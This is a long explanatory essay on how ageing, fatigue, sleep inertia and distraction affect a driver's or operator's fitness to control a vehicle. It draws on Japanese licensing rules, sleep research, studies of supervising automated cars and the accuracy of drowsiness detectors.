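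In trials, 81.6% passed the new test, about 12 percentage points fewer than pass the current one. Whether the new test is worthwhile depends on how likely the extra people who fail are to have accidents. If they stopped driving, and would otherwise have had accidents at the same rate as the 5,270 drivers in the follow-up, 63 people would have to lose their licence to prevent one accident over two years. If they would have had accidents at twice that rate, the number falls to 32. In practice fewer people would lose their licence, because drivers can retake the test during the renewal period.

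The cognitive test has a similar problem. About half of the older drivers who caused fatal crashes in Japan in 2018 had shown no sign of decline on it. The test could still be informative about risk, depending on how many older drivers show no decline overall. If three quarters show none, then the remaining quarter caused half of the fatal crashes, which would make them three times as likely as the rest to cause one.

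### What happens to people who stop driving

Drivers who lose their licence still need to get to the shops. In *What an ageing world can learn from Japan's campaign*, Tochibayashi and Ota cite a government survey in which more than 60% of people aged 65 to 74 relied on their own car, as did 26.4% of those aged 80 or over. People in small towns and villages depended on cars the most.

Giving up driving may also damage people's health. *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation* cites a review that linked it to depressive symptoms and worse general health. People often stop driving because their health is failing, so these studies can make stopping look more harmful than it is. But someone who can no longer visit friends could plausibly become depressed.

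Some former drivers also walk or cycle beside traffic instead, which is dangerous at their age. Of the 697 people aged 80 or over who died on Japan's roads in 2025, 365 were on foot, 99 were on bicycles and 207 were in cars. *Trends in and Risk Factors for Bicycle-Related Mortality* warns that encouraging older people to switch from cars to bicycles may increase fatal injuries.

In March 2017, Japan began requiring every driver aged 75 or over whose cognitive test suggested dementia to see a doctor before renewing their license. Inada, Tomio and colleagues (2023, *Journal of the American Geriatrics Society*) found that by the end of 2019, older drivers had had about 3,670 fewer collisions than earlier trends predicted, but about 960 more older people than expected had been injured as pedestrians or cyclists.

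For every four collisions that the rule seems to have prevented, one more older person was hurt while walking or cycling. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a collision may hurt several people or cause only minor injuries. The estimates also assume that earlier trends would have continued. Still, counting only collisions by drivers will overstate what the rule achieved.

Studies in other countries have had similar results. Hakamies-Blomqvist, Johansson and Lundberg (1996) compared Finland, which required medical checks for drivers from the age of 70, with Sweden, which didn't. Finland's older drivers were no safer, but more of its older pedestrians and cyclists were killed. *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits* (Siren and Meng, 2012) reports much the same after Denmark introduced a cognitive test for older drivers. The Japanese rule may have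 done better because it targeted people with signs of dementia, though it had the same side effect.

### A limit on the car instead of the driver

A fixed age limit or a test leaves people with either a full licence or none. In May 2022 Japan introduced an option in between, a licence that covers only "support cars" fitted with certain safety devices. According to a 2025 circular from the Kagawa prefectural police, the licence is for people who feel uneasy about driving but don't want to stop.

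To qualify, the car must have either automatic emergency braking that meets the national safety standard, or both automatic braking and pedal-error control that the transport ministry has certified. A car with a manual gearbox doesn't need the pedal-error control. Devices that an owner adds later don't count. According to Aichi Prefecture, 129 models from Japanese manufacturers qualified in August 2022.

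The restriction is voluntary and requires no test. Drivers can apply at any time, usually for free, but those with a licence for larger vehicles must give up that licence first, since it would also allow them to drive ordinary cars. Anyone who then drives a car without the devices breaks the conditions of their licence.

Getting the restriction lifted is harder. According to a leaflet from the Fukui prefectural police, the driver must pay for an official review, which includes a check of their driving unless they have completed a course at an approved driving school. The police can refuse if they think lifting the restriction would be dangerous. Drivers can therefore choose to restrict their own driving, but need someone else's agreement to remove the restriction. This is sensible because people may not notice their own decline.

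The obvious weakness is that only people who already know they have a problem apply. A driver who hasn't noticed any decline has no reason to accept the restriction, and the rules offer no reward for doing so. Japan has also been phasing in a requirement for automatic braking on new domestic models since November 2021. Someone who buys a new car may therefore get the protection without changing their licence, and the restriction would only stop them from borrowing an older car.

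It might do more good as an alternative for people who narrowly fail the skills test. At present the police can refuse to renew their licence, which stops them from driving. Some of them might be safe enough in a car that can brake for itself. Others, such as those who don't look for traffic at a stop sign, would not be. According to the Fukui leaflet, the devices may not work properly above certain speeds, and drivers must still watch the road and operate the car.

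### Making every car correct the mistake

Older drivers account for an unusually large share of pedal errors. Drivers aged 75 or over were involved in 60% of Japan's fatal crashes caused by pedal errors in 2023, according to Tochibayashi and Ota. A pedal-error device limits the engine's power when the driver stamps on the accelerator while starting off or moving very slowly. Some versions use sensors to detect obstacles in front of the car.

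Toyota's version works even when there is no obstacle, and has to infer what the driver means to do. SoraNews24 reports that it reduces sudden acceleration unless there are signs that the driver intends it, such as a recent press of the brake, an uphill slope or an indicator light. The device can make the same kind of error as a system that predicts lane changes, but the error only makes the car pull away slowly. This does little harm in a car park and more at a busy junction.

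In June 2025 Japan's transport ministry announced that every automatic passenger car made from September 2028 must have a pedal-error device, with imported cars following a year later. About 90% of new cars in Japan already had one when Tochibayashi and Ota wrote, so the requirement will mostly affect the remaining models. It won't apply to older cars already on the road.

The devices also address only part of the problem. Mishandled controls of all kinds, including steering, caused 330 of Japan's 2,495 fatal crashes in 2025. In the police follow-up, the main cause of older drivers' accidents was failing to look. Japan's transport ministry said in June 2026 that it would promote a second generation of support cars, with better versions of the current devices and new ones designed to prevent older drivers' accidents.

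### Is it discrimination?

A fixed age limit takes authority away from people who may be able to do the job. The strongest legal version of this objection comes from *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), a case about flight engineers, who monitored an airliner's systems from a third seat in the cockpit. Western Air Lines made them retire at 60, and the US Supreme Court ruled against the airline. The Court held that an employer can defend such a rule by showing either that it had good reason to believe nearly all workers over that age would be unable to do the job safely, or that assessing them individually would be impossible or highly impractical.

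In *Prigge* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a collective agreement that made Lufthansa pilots stop flying at 60, because national and international rules let them continue until 65. In *Fries* (2017), the court upheld the limit of 65 for commercial flights.

Defenders of age limits can reply that age differs from race or sex, because almost everyone is young and then old. A rule that stops every pilot at 65 treats people equally over their whole lives, even though it treats a pilot of 64 and a pilot of 66 differently. It also spares older pilots from proving their fitness to an examiner who may be biased or mistaken. The argument is weaker when the limit changes, because a pilot who had to retire at 60 in October 2006 lost five years of work that a slightly younger colleague kept.

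The test in *Criswell* is whether there is a practical way to assess people individually, and it is useful outside the law too. Drivers can be assessed this way, and the Japanese skills test costs 3,650 yen. Pilots' skill can also be tested individually, but doctors can only roughly assess a pilot's risk of suddenly falling ill, so the case for an age limit is stronger for that risk.

Japan's skills test still treats drivers differently by age, because a 40-year-old who runs the same red light doesn't have to take it. Crash rates don't fully justify this, since drivers in their twenties cause nearly as many fatal crashes per licence as drivers in their seventies. (Many countries do put special conditions on new drivers.) A better justification is that the same violation may have different causes at different ages. A 25-year-old who runs a red light probably saw it, so the police would learn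 nothing new from a driving test, but an 80-year-old may not have seen it, and a test could reveal that.

Public opinion may also lead governments to restrict older drivers more than the evidence justifies. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes* cites a 2019 police survey in which 80% of 2,000 people wanted further changes to the licensing of older drivers, and suggests that negative perceptions and misunderstandings of their crash risk may explain why nobody has questioned the strict rules. Older people sometimes resist, as in Japan, which required older drivers to display a sign on their cars in 2008 but withdrew the requirement the next year after strong opposition, according to *Association Between Older Drivers' Signs and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Japan*.

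Fitting pedal-error control to every new car avoids the objection, because the system responds to the mistake whatever the driver's age. It takes a little authority from every driver for a few seconds, in a situation where hardly anyone has a good reason to use it. Designers can do this for a mistake that is easy to recognise, such as flooring the accelerator in front of a wall, but it is much harder to do for a driver's failure to look.

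## How do fatigue and other passing conditions change what an operator can control?

People of any age can fail to look when they are tired, distracted, drunk or ill. Unlike ageing, fatigue can get worse when a machine takes over more of the work.

### Time awake and the body clock

Alertness depends largely on two processes. Pressure to sleep builds up while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The body clock pushes people to stay awake at some hours and to sleep at others, however long they have been up. The Zurich researcher Alexander Borbély proposed this *two-process model* in 1982. In a version published two years later, sleep pressure S changes like this:

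- while awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)
- while asleep: S = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

S₀ is the pressure at the start and t is the time in hours. With these figures, eight hours of sleep clear about 85% of the pressure and five hours clear about 70%. But the second constant is uncertain. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, notes that some later estimates put it at 2.2 hours or less. Five hours of sleep would then clear at least 90%, and a short night would do less harm than the original model implies.

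To separate the two processes, researchers have kept volunteers on "days" of 28 hours or longer, so that their waking hours shift relative to the body clock. Dijk reports that the clock's push to stay awake is strongest at about 22:00 and weakest at about 06:00, whereas the original model assumed an afternoon peak. This timing is why people stay fairly alert through a normal 16-hour day and then lose alertness quickly if they stay up.

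Being awake for a long time and working in the early morning impair performance more together than the sum of their separate effects. People who had been awake for 25 hours did only slightly worse than usual on a test at 22:00, and people who had been up for five to ten hours did fairly well at 06:00. But people who had been awake for 20 to 25 hours did very badly at 06:00. A surgeon who got up at seven and is still operating at four the next morning is close to that combination.

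Weeks of short sleep make people respond much more slowly at their worst hours, but may barely affect them at their best. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* (2016) compared people on restricted sleep with people who slept enough. At the best time, both groups took about 0.3 seconds to respond to a signal. At the worst, the group with enough sleep averaged 0.6 seconds and the restricted group averaged 2.6 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 72 metres. Someone who tested the restricted group only in the evening could easily have concluded that they were fit to work all night.

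Much of the danger comes from *lapses*, in which a person briefly fails to respond or responds very late. Researchers usually count any reaction slower than half a second as a lapse. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* (Chua, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) analysed tests of 160 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 who stayed awake for at least 24 hours. Every two hours, they spent ten minutes pressing a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen, at random intervals of one to nine seconds. During the night, people in the best quarter averaged between 0 and 14 lapses per test, while those in the worst quarter averaged between 31 and 53.

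These differences between people are fairly stable and partly predictable. Chua and colleagues used one test, taken while the volunteers were still rested, to sort them into the best quarter, the middle half and the worst quarter. They placed about 70% of the volunteers correctly, compared with 37% by chance. That is too inaccurate to decide who may work nights, but it suggests that one limit on hours can't suit everyone.

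### Hours awake and blood alcohol

Regulators can't tell from a count of lapses how much fatigue is too much, so researchers have compared fatigue with alcohol, for which many countries already have legal limits. Dawson and Reid, in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), found that about 18 hours awake impaired hand-eye coordination as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in Australia.

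In *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with more tests. Their 39 volunteers, 20 of them long-haul truck drivers, stayed awake for 28 hours on one occasion and drank measured doses of alcohol on another.

| Test | Hours awake equal to 0.05% alcohol | Hours awake equal to 0.1% alcohol | Share of people who got as bad as at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
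| Watching a clock-like display for rare signals (speed) | 17.1 | 18.1 | 82% |
| Simple reaction time (speed) | 18.0 | 18.7 | 76% |
| Tracking a moving target | 18.3 | 19.0 | 74% |
| Remembering a sequence of positions | 18.1 | 17.9 | 86% |

The last row can't be literally true, since nobody reaches the equivalent of 0.1% before the equivalent of 0.05%. The order is reversed because each average includes only the people whose performance fell to that level, and the two groups were different. Leaving out the people whose performance fell least also makes the equivalent times look shorter than they would be for the whole group.

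The volunteers had woken at about 05:45, so their eighteenth hour awake ended shortly before midnight, when the body clock's signal to stay awake was already weakening. Someone who woke at noon might reach the same level of impairment after a different number of hours. Fatigue also differs from drunkenness. Alcohol made people less accurate on every test, while 28 hours without sleep had little or no effect on logical reasoning and visual search. Williamson and colleagues suggest that these harder tests may have been interesting enough to keep people alert.

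Driving tests give similar results after a whole night awake. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, Lowrie and Brownlow (2020) tested 30 young adults in a simulator after 24 hours without sleep and, on another day, after enough wine to put them just over the Scottish limit, also 0.05%. Lack of sleep added 0.63 seconds to their average reaction time, and alcohol added 0.12 seconds. In *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* (2012), a night awake made drivers on real roads weave about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.08% would, and many of the drives ended early because of fatigue.

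These comparisons make a good case that someone who has been up all night shouldn't have more authority over a car than someone over the drink-drive limit. They are less convincing for someone in their seventeenth hour awake, which many people reach every evening. None of the experiments measured crashes.

### Too much to do, or too little

Fatigue can come from the work itself as well as from lack of sleep. An operator with too many tasks becomes overloaded. One who only watches a machine that rarely needs help has too little to do, and can become drowsy even when rested. Williamson and colleagues' results hint at this, because monotonous watching was among the abilities that lack of sleep affected most.

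Automation replaces driving with watching, and *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the two. In three simulator experiments, 59 people drove for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving car for the same length of time, keeping their hands on the wheel. Electrodes recorded the slow rolling eye movements that occur as people drift towards sleep. After each drive, the volunteers took a five-minute reaction test.

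| Experiment | Slow eye movements, driving | Slow eye movements, supervising | Lapses afterwards, driving | Lapses afterwards, supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Second | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| With music | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

These people had followed their usual routine, which for most meant about six hours of sleep a night. Flynn-Evans and colleagues conclude that supervision "unmasks" sleepiness that driving had hidden. In the second experiment, people who usually slept less had more slow eye movements while supervising, which supports this conclusion, but the link wasn't significant in the other two experiments. The supervisors never had to take control, so the experiments can't show how well they would have done it.

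The German insurers' accident research unit, UDV, tested this in an experiment described in *Tiredness and level 3* (2017). Sixty people spent up to an hour in a driving simulator. Half had slept for about five hours and half for about eight. Within each group, half drove and half sat in a car that drove itself but could prompt them to take over. Those in the self-driving car didn't have to watch the road, but they had no phone and nothing else to do. Trained observers rated participants' tiredness from signs such as yawning and long blinks.

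| Sleep the night before | Who drove | Time until half were moderately tired |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | The car | About 20 minutes |
| About 5 hours | The person | About 40 minutes |
| About 8 hours | The car | About 35 minutes |
| About 8 hours | The person | Few signs of tiredness after an hour |

Automation therefore made rested people drowsy about as quickly as a short night's sleep made people drowsy when they were driving themselves. The short sleepers took part in the evening and the others during the day, so differences between the two groups could also reflect the time of day. The comparison between driving and being driven doesn't have this problem.

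When heavy rain set in, the car issued a takeover request, and five seconds later the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Nine in ten people in the automated car had their hands and feet in place within 4 seconds and had switched off the automation within 7. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than people who had driven throughout. They still dealt with the braking car about as well as those drivers did. UDV concluded that an automated drive shouldn't last more than 15 minutes if the driver has nothing to do. That limit seems strict given how well the drivers coped, although they only had to slow down.

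### Taking over after sleep

Some drivers in automated cars will fall asleep, whether or not the rules allow it. People are groggy after waking, a state called *sleep inertia* that can last up to half an hour.

Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, let 31 people fall asleep in a simulator, confirmed stable sleep from their brain waves, and woke them to drive. Fifteen seconds after waking, they made more errors than when they were alert. They stayed in their lane very poorly for the first three minutes and then recovered quickly. They also drove more slowly than usual, and their speed was unsteady for at least ten minutes.

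How long a sleeping driver needs to take over depends on what counts as taking over. *Resync* (2021) cites experiments by Wörle and colleagues in which 60 seconds was enough. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), a study at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, nine volunteers took a minute and a half on average and up to three and a half minutes, but they were not hurried and may have taken longer than they needed. Even 60 seconds is six times the minimum a driver has under Regulation 157 before the car starts to stop, and lane keeping may still be poor after that time.

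Under a procedure that NASA developed, pilots may nap for up to 40 minutes during a flight. The limit is meant to keep them out of deep sleep, and guidelines recommend that they wait another 15 to 20 minutes before returning to duty. In 2011 an Air Canada first officer went back to the controls less than a minute after waking, and investigators named sleep inertia as the main cause of the incident that followed, which injured seven passengers.

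*Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the nap rule would work in cars. In the study, 24 people napped for 20, 40 or 60 minutes before driving through a simulated town. Longer naps led to slower takeovers but not to more driving errors. The errors depended on how deeply people had slept, which a timer can't measure. The volunteers had slept only about four hours the night before, and people that short of sleep tend to reach deep sleep quickly, so a time limit might work better for drivers who are less tired.

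In a second paper on the same experiment, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig and colleagues report that people woken from deeper sleep had slow brain waves typical of drowsiness but a raised heart rate. The researchers suspect that stress caused the raised heart rate. A louder alarm might therefore agitate a driver without making them think any faster.

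Even so, a driver who is groggy from a nap may be safer than a sleepy one who carries on. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues found that lane keeping recovered soon after a nap but didn't recover in sleepy drivers who had not napped. Unlike the sleepy drivers, the groggy ones also slowed down to compensate.

### Distraction, alcohol and sudden illness

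Distraction comes and goes in seconds. Adaptable automation lets drivers choose how much of the work to hand to the car, so it would suit distracted drivers well if they handed over more. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) tested whether they do in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*. Each of 29 people drove the same simulated route six times, doing sums aloud on three of the drives, and could switch the cruise control on and off as they liked.

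Doing sums while driving made no measurable difference to how much people used cruise control. In light traffic, they used it 53% of the time when distracted and 52% when not. They did notice the extra load, saying that it was harder to drive safely. Heavy traffic with roadworks reduced use to a little over 40%, so people drove by hand more when driving was more demanding. That may have been sensible, since cruise control is less useful in traffic that keeps changing. It was also awkward to use in this simulator, where pressing the brake didn't switch it off.

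The effects of alcohol last for hours, and lack of sleep strengthens them. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* (1995) describes an experiment in which people who had spent five hours a night in bed for five nights became as sleepy on one dose of alcohol as people who had spent eight hours a night in bed became on double that dose. A driver who is under the legal limit but short of sleep may therefore be less fit to drive than a breath test suggests.

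Sudden illness makes it easier to decide who should have authority. A driver who has had a stroke may have no ability left to drive, so any competent action by the car is an improvement. Designing the system is no simpler, because it is hard for the car to recognise the collapse and stop safely.

### Should a tired operator do less?

If authority should not exceed ability, a tired driver should have less authority. The expected-loss rule for choosing between a warning and automatic action leads to the same conclusion, but it treats the operator's chance of responding as fixed. UDV's results suggest that this chance can fall when the machine takes over the driving.

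A simple calculation shows when automation is still worthwhile. Suppose a person responds properly to an emergency with probability r when driving and a lower probability r′ after a spell of supervising. The automation deals with most emergencies itself and leaves a share k to the person. If it causes no new emergencies, it prevents accidents overall when

k(1 − r′) < 1 − r.

If supervising automation lowers a rested driver's chance of handling an emergency from 0.98 to 0.8, the automation must handle at least 90% of emergencies alone to break even. It needs to handle only half if supervising lowers a tired driver's chance from 0.8 to 0.6. These invented numbers illustrate how automation that makes both drivers drowsier could still help the tired one while harming the rested one.

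The best remedy also depends on why the operator is tired. If the operator has too much to do, reducing the workload makes sense. Automatic braking helped the distracted students in Inagaki and Itoh's experiment, but they were distracted for only a few minutes, so the result is only indirect evidence about people tired from hours of overload.

For a rested person with too little to do, the evidence favours giving some work back. Handing control to a drowsy driver, as HAVEit does, seemed the wrong response, but it might help a driver who is merely bored. UDV suggests another option, a secondary task that the car controls. However, alert drivers absorbed in such a task took about as long to take over as the tired ones did, so it would mainly be worthwhile if it stopped people from falling asleep. Music might help with less distraction. In the experiment by Flynn-Evans and colleagues that included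 music, supervising caused no extra lapses, although people still had more slow eye movements.

Neither remedy does much for someone who hasn't slept. UDV's short sleepers lasted twice as long when they drove themselves, but half were still moderately tired after 40 minutes. Keeping them busy delayed their fatigue by about 20 minutes, during which a drowsy person was in charge of the car. Only sleep removes this kind of fatigue, so it is better to stop, or to let the person sleep if the car can drive itself and allow several minutes for waking.

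Much of the conflict disappears if the machine takes over only when the driver fails to act. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver with all the ordinary work, so it shouldn't make them drowsier. Automation that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead for an hour removes the work that was keeping the driver awake. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite studies in which crash-avoidance features like emergency braking reduced the risk of an accident by 27% to 56%.

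### Limits on working hours

Employers can also manage fatigue before work starts, by limiting hours. US rules for airline pilots, in force since 2014, take the body clock into account. With a normal crew of two and no more than two flights, pilots may be on duty for up to 14 hours if they report between 07:00 and noon, but only nine if they report between midnight and 04:00. They must have ten hours off beforehand, with a chance to sleep for eight. Rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2008 limit operators at nuclear power plants to 16 hours' work in any 24 hours and 72 hours' work in any seven days.

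Such limits are easy to check and don't rely on tired people to judge themselves. They also apply before anyone has to decide whether a machine should take over. But they restrict hours at work instead of hours awake. A reactor operator who gets up an hour before a 16-hour shift has been awake for 17 hours by the end, about when Williamson's volunteers began to perform like people at the drink-drive limit. A pilot who wakes at 07:00, reports at 17:00 and works the permitted 12 hours finishes at 05:00, after 22 hours awake.

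Time off doesn't guarantee sleep either. Dijk says that people who go to bed in the early morning, as many night workers do, tend to sleep badly after the first few hours because their body clock is waking them up. Limits on hours also don't account for differences in resilience like those among Chua's volunteers, and they can't prevent the drowsiness that sets in after half an hour of watching a machine. The pilots' rules partly allow for this by requiring each pilot to declare that they are fit before a flight, but this again relies on people judging their own condition.

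Private drivers have no such limits. The British Highway Code tells them to be fit to drive and suggests a nap or a caffeinated drink if they are tired, so a surgeon driving home after a night shift has to decide whether that is enough. After Lowrie and Brownlow gave their sleep-deprived volunteers a cup of coffee, the volunteers felt more capable of driving but kept to their lane less well than before.

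## Can a machine tell that an operator is unfit?

Tired people judge their own fatigue poorly, so engineers have tried to measure it. A sensor records a signal such as the operator's eyelid movements, steering or heartbeat. Software reduces the recording to a few numbers, then uses a threshold or statistical model to turn them into an estimate, often just "drowsy" or "awake".

Developers then have to check the estimate, but nobody can measure drowsiness directly. Many compare it with ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"). According to *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, the scale's creators first tested people at four in the morning after a night without sleep. These people tended to miss signals when their eyes rolled slowly and alpha activity, a brain rhythm, rose sharply. The researchers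 then developed the scale to reflect such physical signs.

The scale relies on tired people to judge themselves, so some researchers ask other people to rate videos of the driver's face. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* used five raters, and cites evidence that such ratings correlate with self-ratings, brain activity and driving performance. Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025) compared four datasets in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* and found that objective labels marked people as drowsy far more often than self-ratings did. However, each dataset used only one kind of label, and participants were tired for different reasons across the datasets, so the labels may not explain the difference.

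### Eyelids and gaze

A camera facing the driver can measure how far their eyes are open. The usual summary is PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are closed. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study, counted drivers as drowsy when their eyes were closed at least 30% of the time or for two seconds at a stretch. This measure of drowsiness was associated with accidents, but how sleepy the drivers felt was not. That is a good reason to measure drowsiness instead of asking drivers about it.

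A fixed threshold for judging that eyes are closed can fail because of glasses, poor light, head movements or differences in eye shape. The study's software therefore kept adjusting the threshold as each person drove.

Cameras can also estimate where a driver is looking, and developers can check the estimate by asking people to look at known points in the car. If the camera can't see the eyes, the software can use the direction of the head instead, but this is only a rough guide. Research cited by the European Commission suggests that looking away from the road for more than two seconds significantly increases the risk of a crash.

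A camera can track where a driver is looking but not what the driver is thinking about. The distracted students in Inagaki and Itoh's experiment may have been looking straight ahead, so a camera might not have detected their distraction.

### Steering

Drowsy drivers tend to make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and their cars wander more within the lane. A car can detect this with sensors it already has. Software typically calculates statistics such as the range and variability of the steering angle over a few seconds, and a model trained on examples uses them to classify the driver as drowsy or awake.

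Some drowsiness detection methods were much less accurate when retested than first reported. Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025), in *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, rebuilt three methods and tested them on simulator data from 82 people, checking the results against brain activity. Accuracy fell from the published 98% to 65% for one method, from 95% to about 50% for another, and from 91% to 70% for the third.

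Nakagama and colleagues got 97% when they tested the first method on its own training data, so its developers had probably tested it that way too. The comparison is less fair to the third method, which was designed to detect drivers on the phone. Even its 70% is misleading, because it found only 5% of the drowsy moments and scored well mainly by labeling people as awake.

Nakagama and colleagues' own method was 88% accurate at detecting drowsiness. It found 70% of the drowsy moments, and 64% of the moments it labeled drowsy were correct. They set aside a tenth of the data for the final test but don't say whether they kept any person's data out of training entirely. If they didn't, the model may have learned individual drivers' habits and would do worse with new drivers. The test also used a straight simulated road, where steering is much simpler than on real roads.

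A more basic problem is that a machine can't assess drivers from their steering when the car steers itself. Flynn-Evans and colleagues found that people drifted towards sleep most in those conditions.

### Heart, skin and brain

Heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, can still be measured when the car is driving itself. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes a system that used heart rate and breathing to classify how drowsy 30 people were in a simulator. It was right 91% of the time with three levels of drowsiness, but only 67% of the time with five.

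These signals also depend on why someone is tired. Wang and colleagues found that people breathed faster when exercise had tired them and more slowly when a monotonous drive had made them drowsy. A detector trained on bored drivers could therefore misjudge someone worn out by physical work. When they combined the four datasets, drowsiness went with a steadier heartbeat, shallower breathing and lower skin conductance. These signs are a more promising basis for a general detector, but Wang and colleagues looked for associations and did not test a detector.

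Brain activity is closer to what researchers want to measure. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), and software compares the strength of slow and fast rhythms. Nakagama and colleagues used

drowsiness = (θ + α) / β,

where θ, α and β are the power of rhythms at 4–8, 8–13 and 13–20 cycles per second. They labelled the highest 22.2% of values as drowsy and the lowest 60% as awake, so even this "objective" truth depends on where someone draws the line. EEG is mainly useful as a check in the laboratory, because movement disturbs the signal and few drivers would put on electrodes before every trip.

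### Does the operator know what is happening?

An operator can be awake and still have lost track of the situation. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to detect this with six kinds of sensor. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what matters, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In the experiment, 31 people managed simulated aircraft tasks for 24 minutes. The simulation paused 12 times for them to answer 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fuel tank would soon fall below its limit.

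The table gives the models' accuracy in predicting overall scores, measured by Q². Q² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average.

| Signals | Q² for overall situation awareness |
|---|---|
| Eye tracking | 0.23 |
| EEG | 0.37 |
| All six kinds of sensor | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking | 0.48 |

The best model therefore predicted about half the variation, and adding more sensors did not always help. It would probably do worse on a new operator, because everyone in the test data was also in the training data. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so test scores could share trials with training scores. Smith and colleagues say the signals contain real information but may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

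In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) estimated drivers' cognitive states without using bodily signals. Twenty people aged 19 to 33 drove through simulated roadworks in a car they could switch in and out of automated driving. They periodically rated their trust in the automation, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. Software used these ratings and each person's use of the automation to build a personal model, which then estimated a range for the states that affected that person's choices.

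For most of the people tested, the range included at least 75% of their later ratings. But a wide range can include most ratings easily, and for one person with a perfect score, the range covered 38% of all the possibilities. The models also predicted whether people would be using the automation a minute later. Given one moment when a person was using it and one when they weren't, the models ranked the two correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

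This could help a car predict that a driver is about to rely on it. It doesn't show whether the driver is fit to take over, because someone can trust the automation completely while falling asleep.

### Why most alarms can be false

Drowsiness alarms, like alarms about traffic, can be mostly false even when the detector is good, because drivers are alert most of the time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver is drowsy for 100 of 10,000 minutes, and the detector catches 90% of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the alert ones. It would flag 90 drowsy minutes and 495 alert ones, so about 85% of the flagged minutes would be false alarms.

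| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drowsy minutes | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 alert minutes | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance that the driver is drowsy from 1% to 15%. That is enough to justify a warning, which costs an alert driver very little. It is seldom enough to justify taking control away, because the machine would do so wrongly more than five times for every time it was right. (The expected-loss rule would allow it only where a wrongful intervention does little harm.)

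Even warnings would become tiresome, because an alert driver would get a false one about every 20 minutes. Real detectors may do worse. Based on the figures for Nakagama and colleagues' best method, if drowsiness were this rare, fewer than one alarm in ten would be for a driver who was actually drowsy.

The same problem has delayed American plans to stop drunk drivers. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from the US road safety regulator, notes that Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. It warns that technology that is 99.9% accurate could still make millions or tens of millions of mistakes.

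If technology for detecting drunk drivers wrongly flagged one sober trip in 1,000, it would stop about 227 million sober trips a year. An official estimate puts the number of alcohol-impaired trips in 2020 at 127 million. Even if the technology stopped every one of those, nearly two thirds of the trips it stopped would be sober. Doing nothing would also do great harm, since 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal limit.

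### Making alarms more reliable

One remedy is to compare drivers with their own usual appearance and steering. A detector built around the average person will mistake naturally narrow eyes or loose steering for drowsiness, and a personal baseline avoids this. But if a driver sets off exhausted, the system may record signs of exhaustion as normal.

Another option is to require several signals to agree. The next table continues the example, assuming that each signal catches 90% of drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5% of alert ones, and that the signals' errors are independent.

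| Signals that must agree | Drowsy minutes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98% |

The improvement is large, although the system misses more drowsy minutes. It depends heavily on the two signals' errors being independent. Suppose low sun or sunglasses made both signals wrong in just 1% of alert minutes, while each signal's overall error rate stayed the same. There would then be about 115 false alarms instead of 25, and only 41% of alarms would be right.

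Waiting for repeated alarms removes brief errors, such as mistaking a squint for sleep, but leaves less time to respond. It does not remove lasting errors, because a detector that misreads an operator's glasses will keep misreading them.

The machine could also take account of when people are likely to be tired. If operators were drowsy in 10% of minutes, as they might be at four in the morning, about 67% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. The same alarm therefore justifies a stronger response at night than at midday.

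A graded response reduces the harm from the false alarms that remain. A car can first show a dashboard message, then sound an alarm if the signs of drowsiness continue. Each step gives the driver a chance to show that they are awake, so the car has better evidence before any drastic intervention. The timing of an intervention also matters. NHTSA thinks that preventing a drunk driver from setting off is likely to be effective, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

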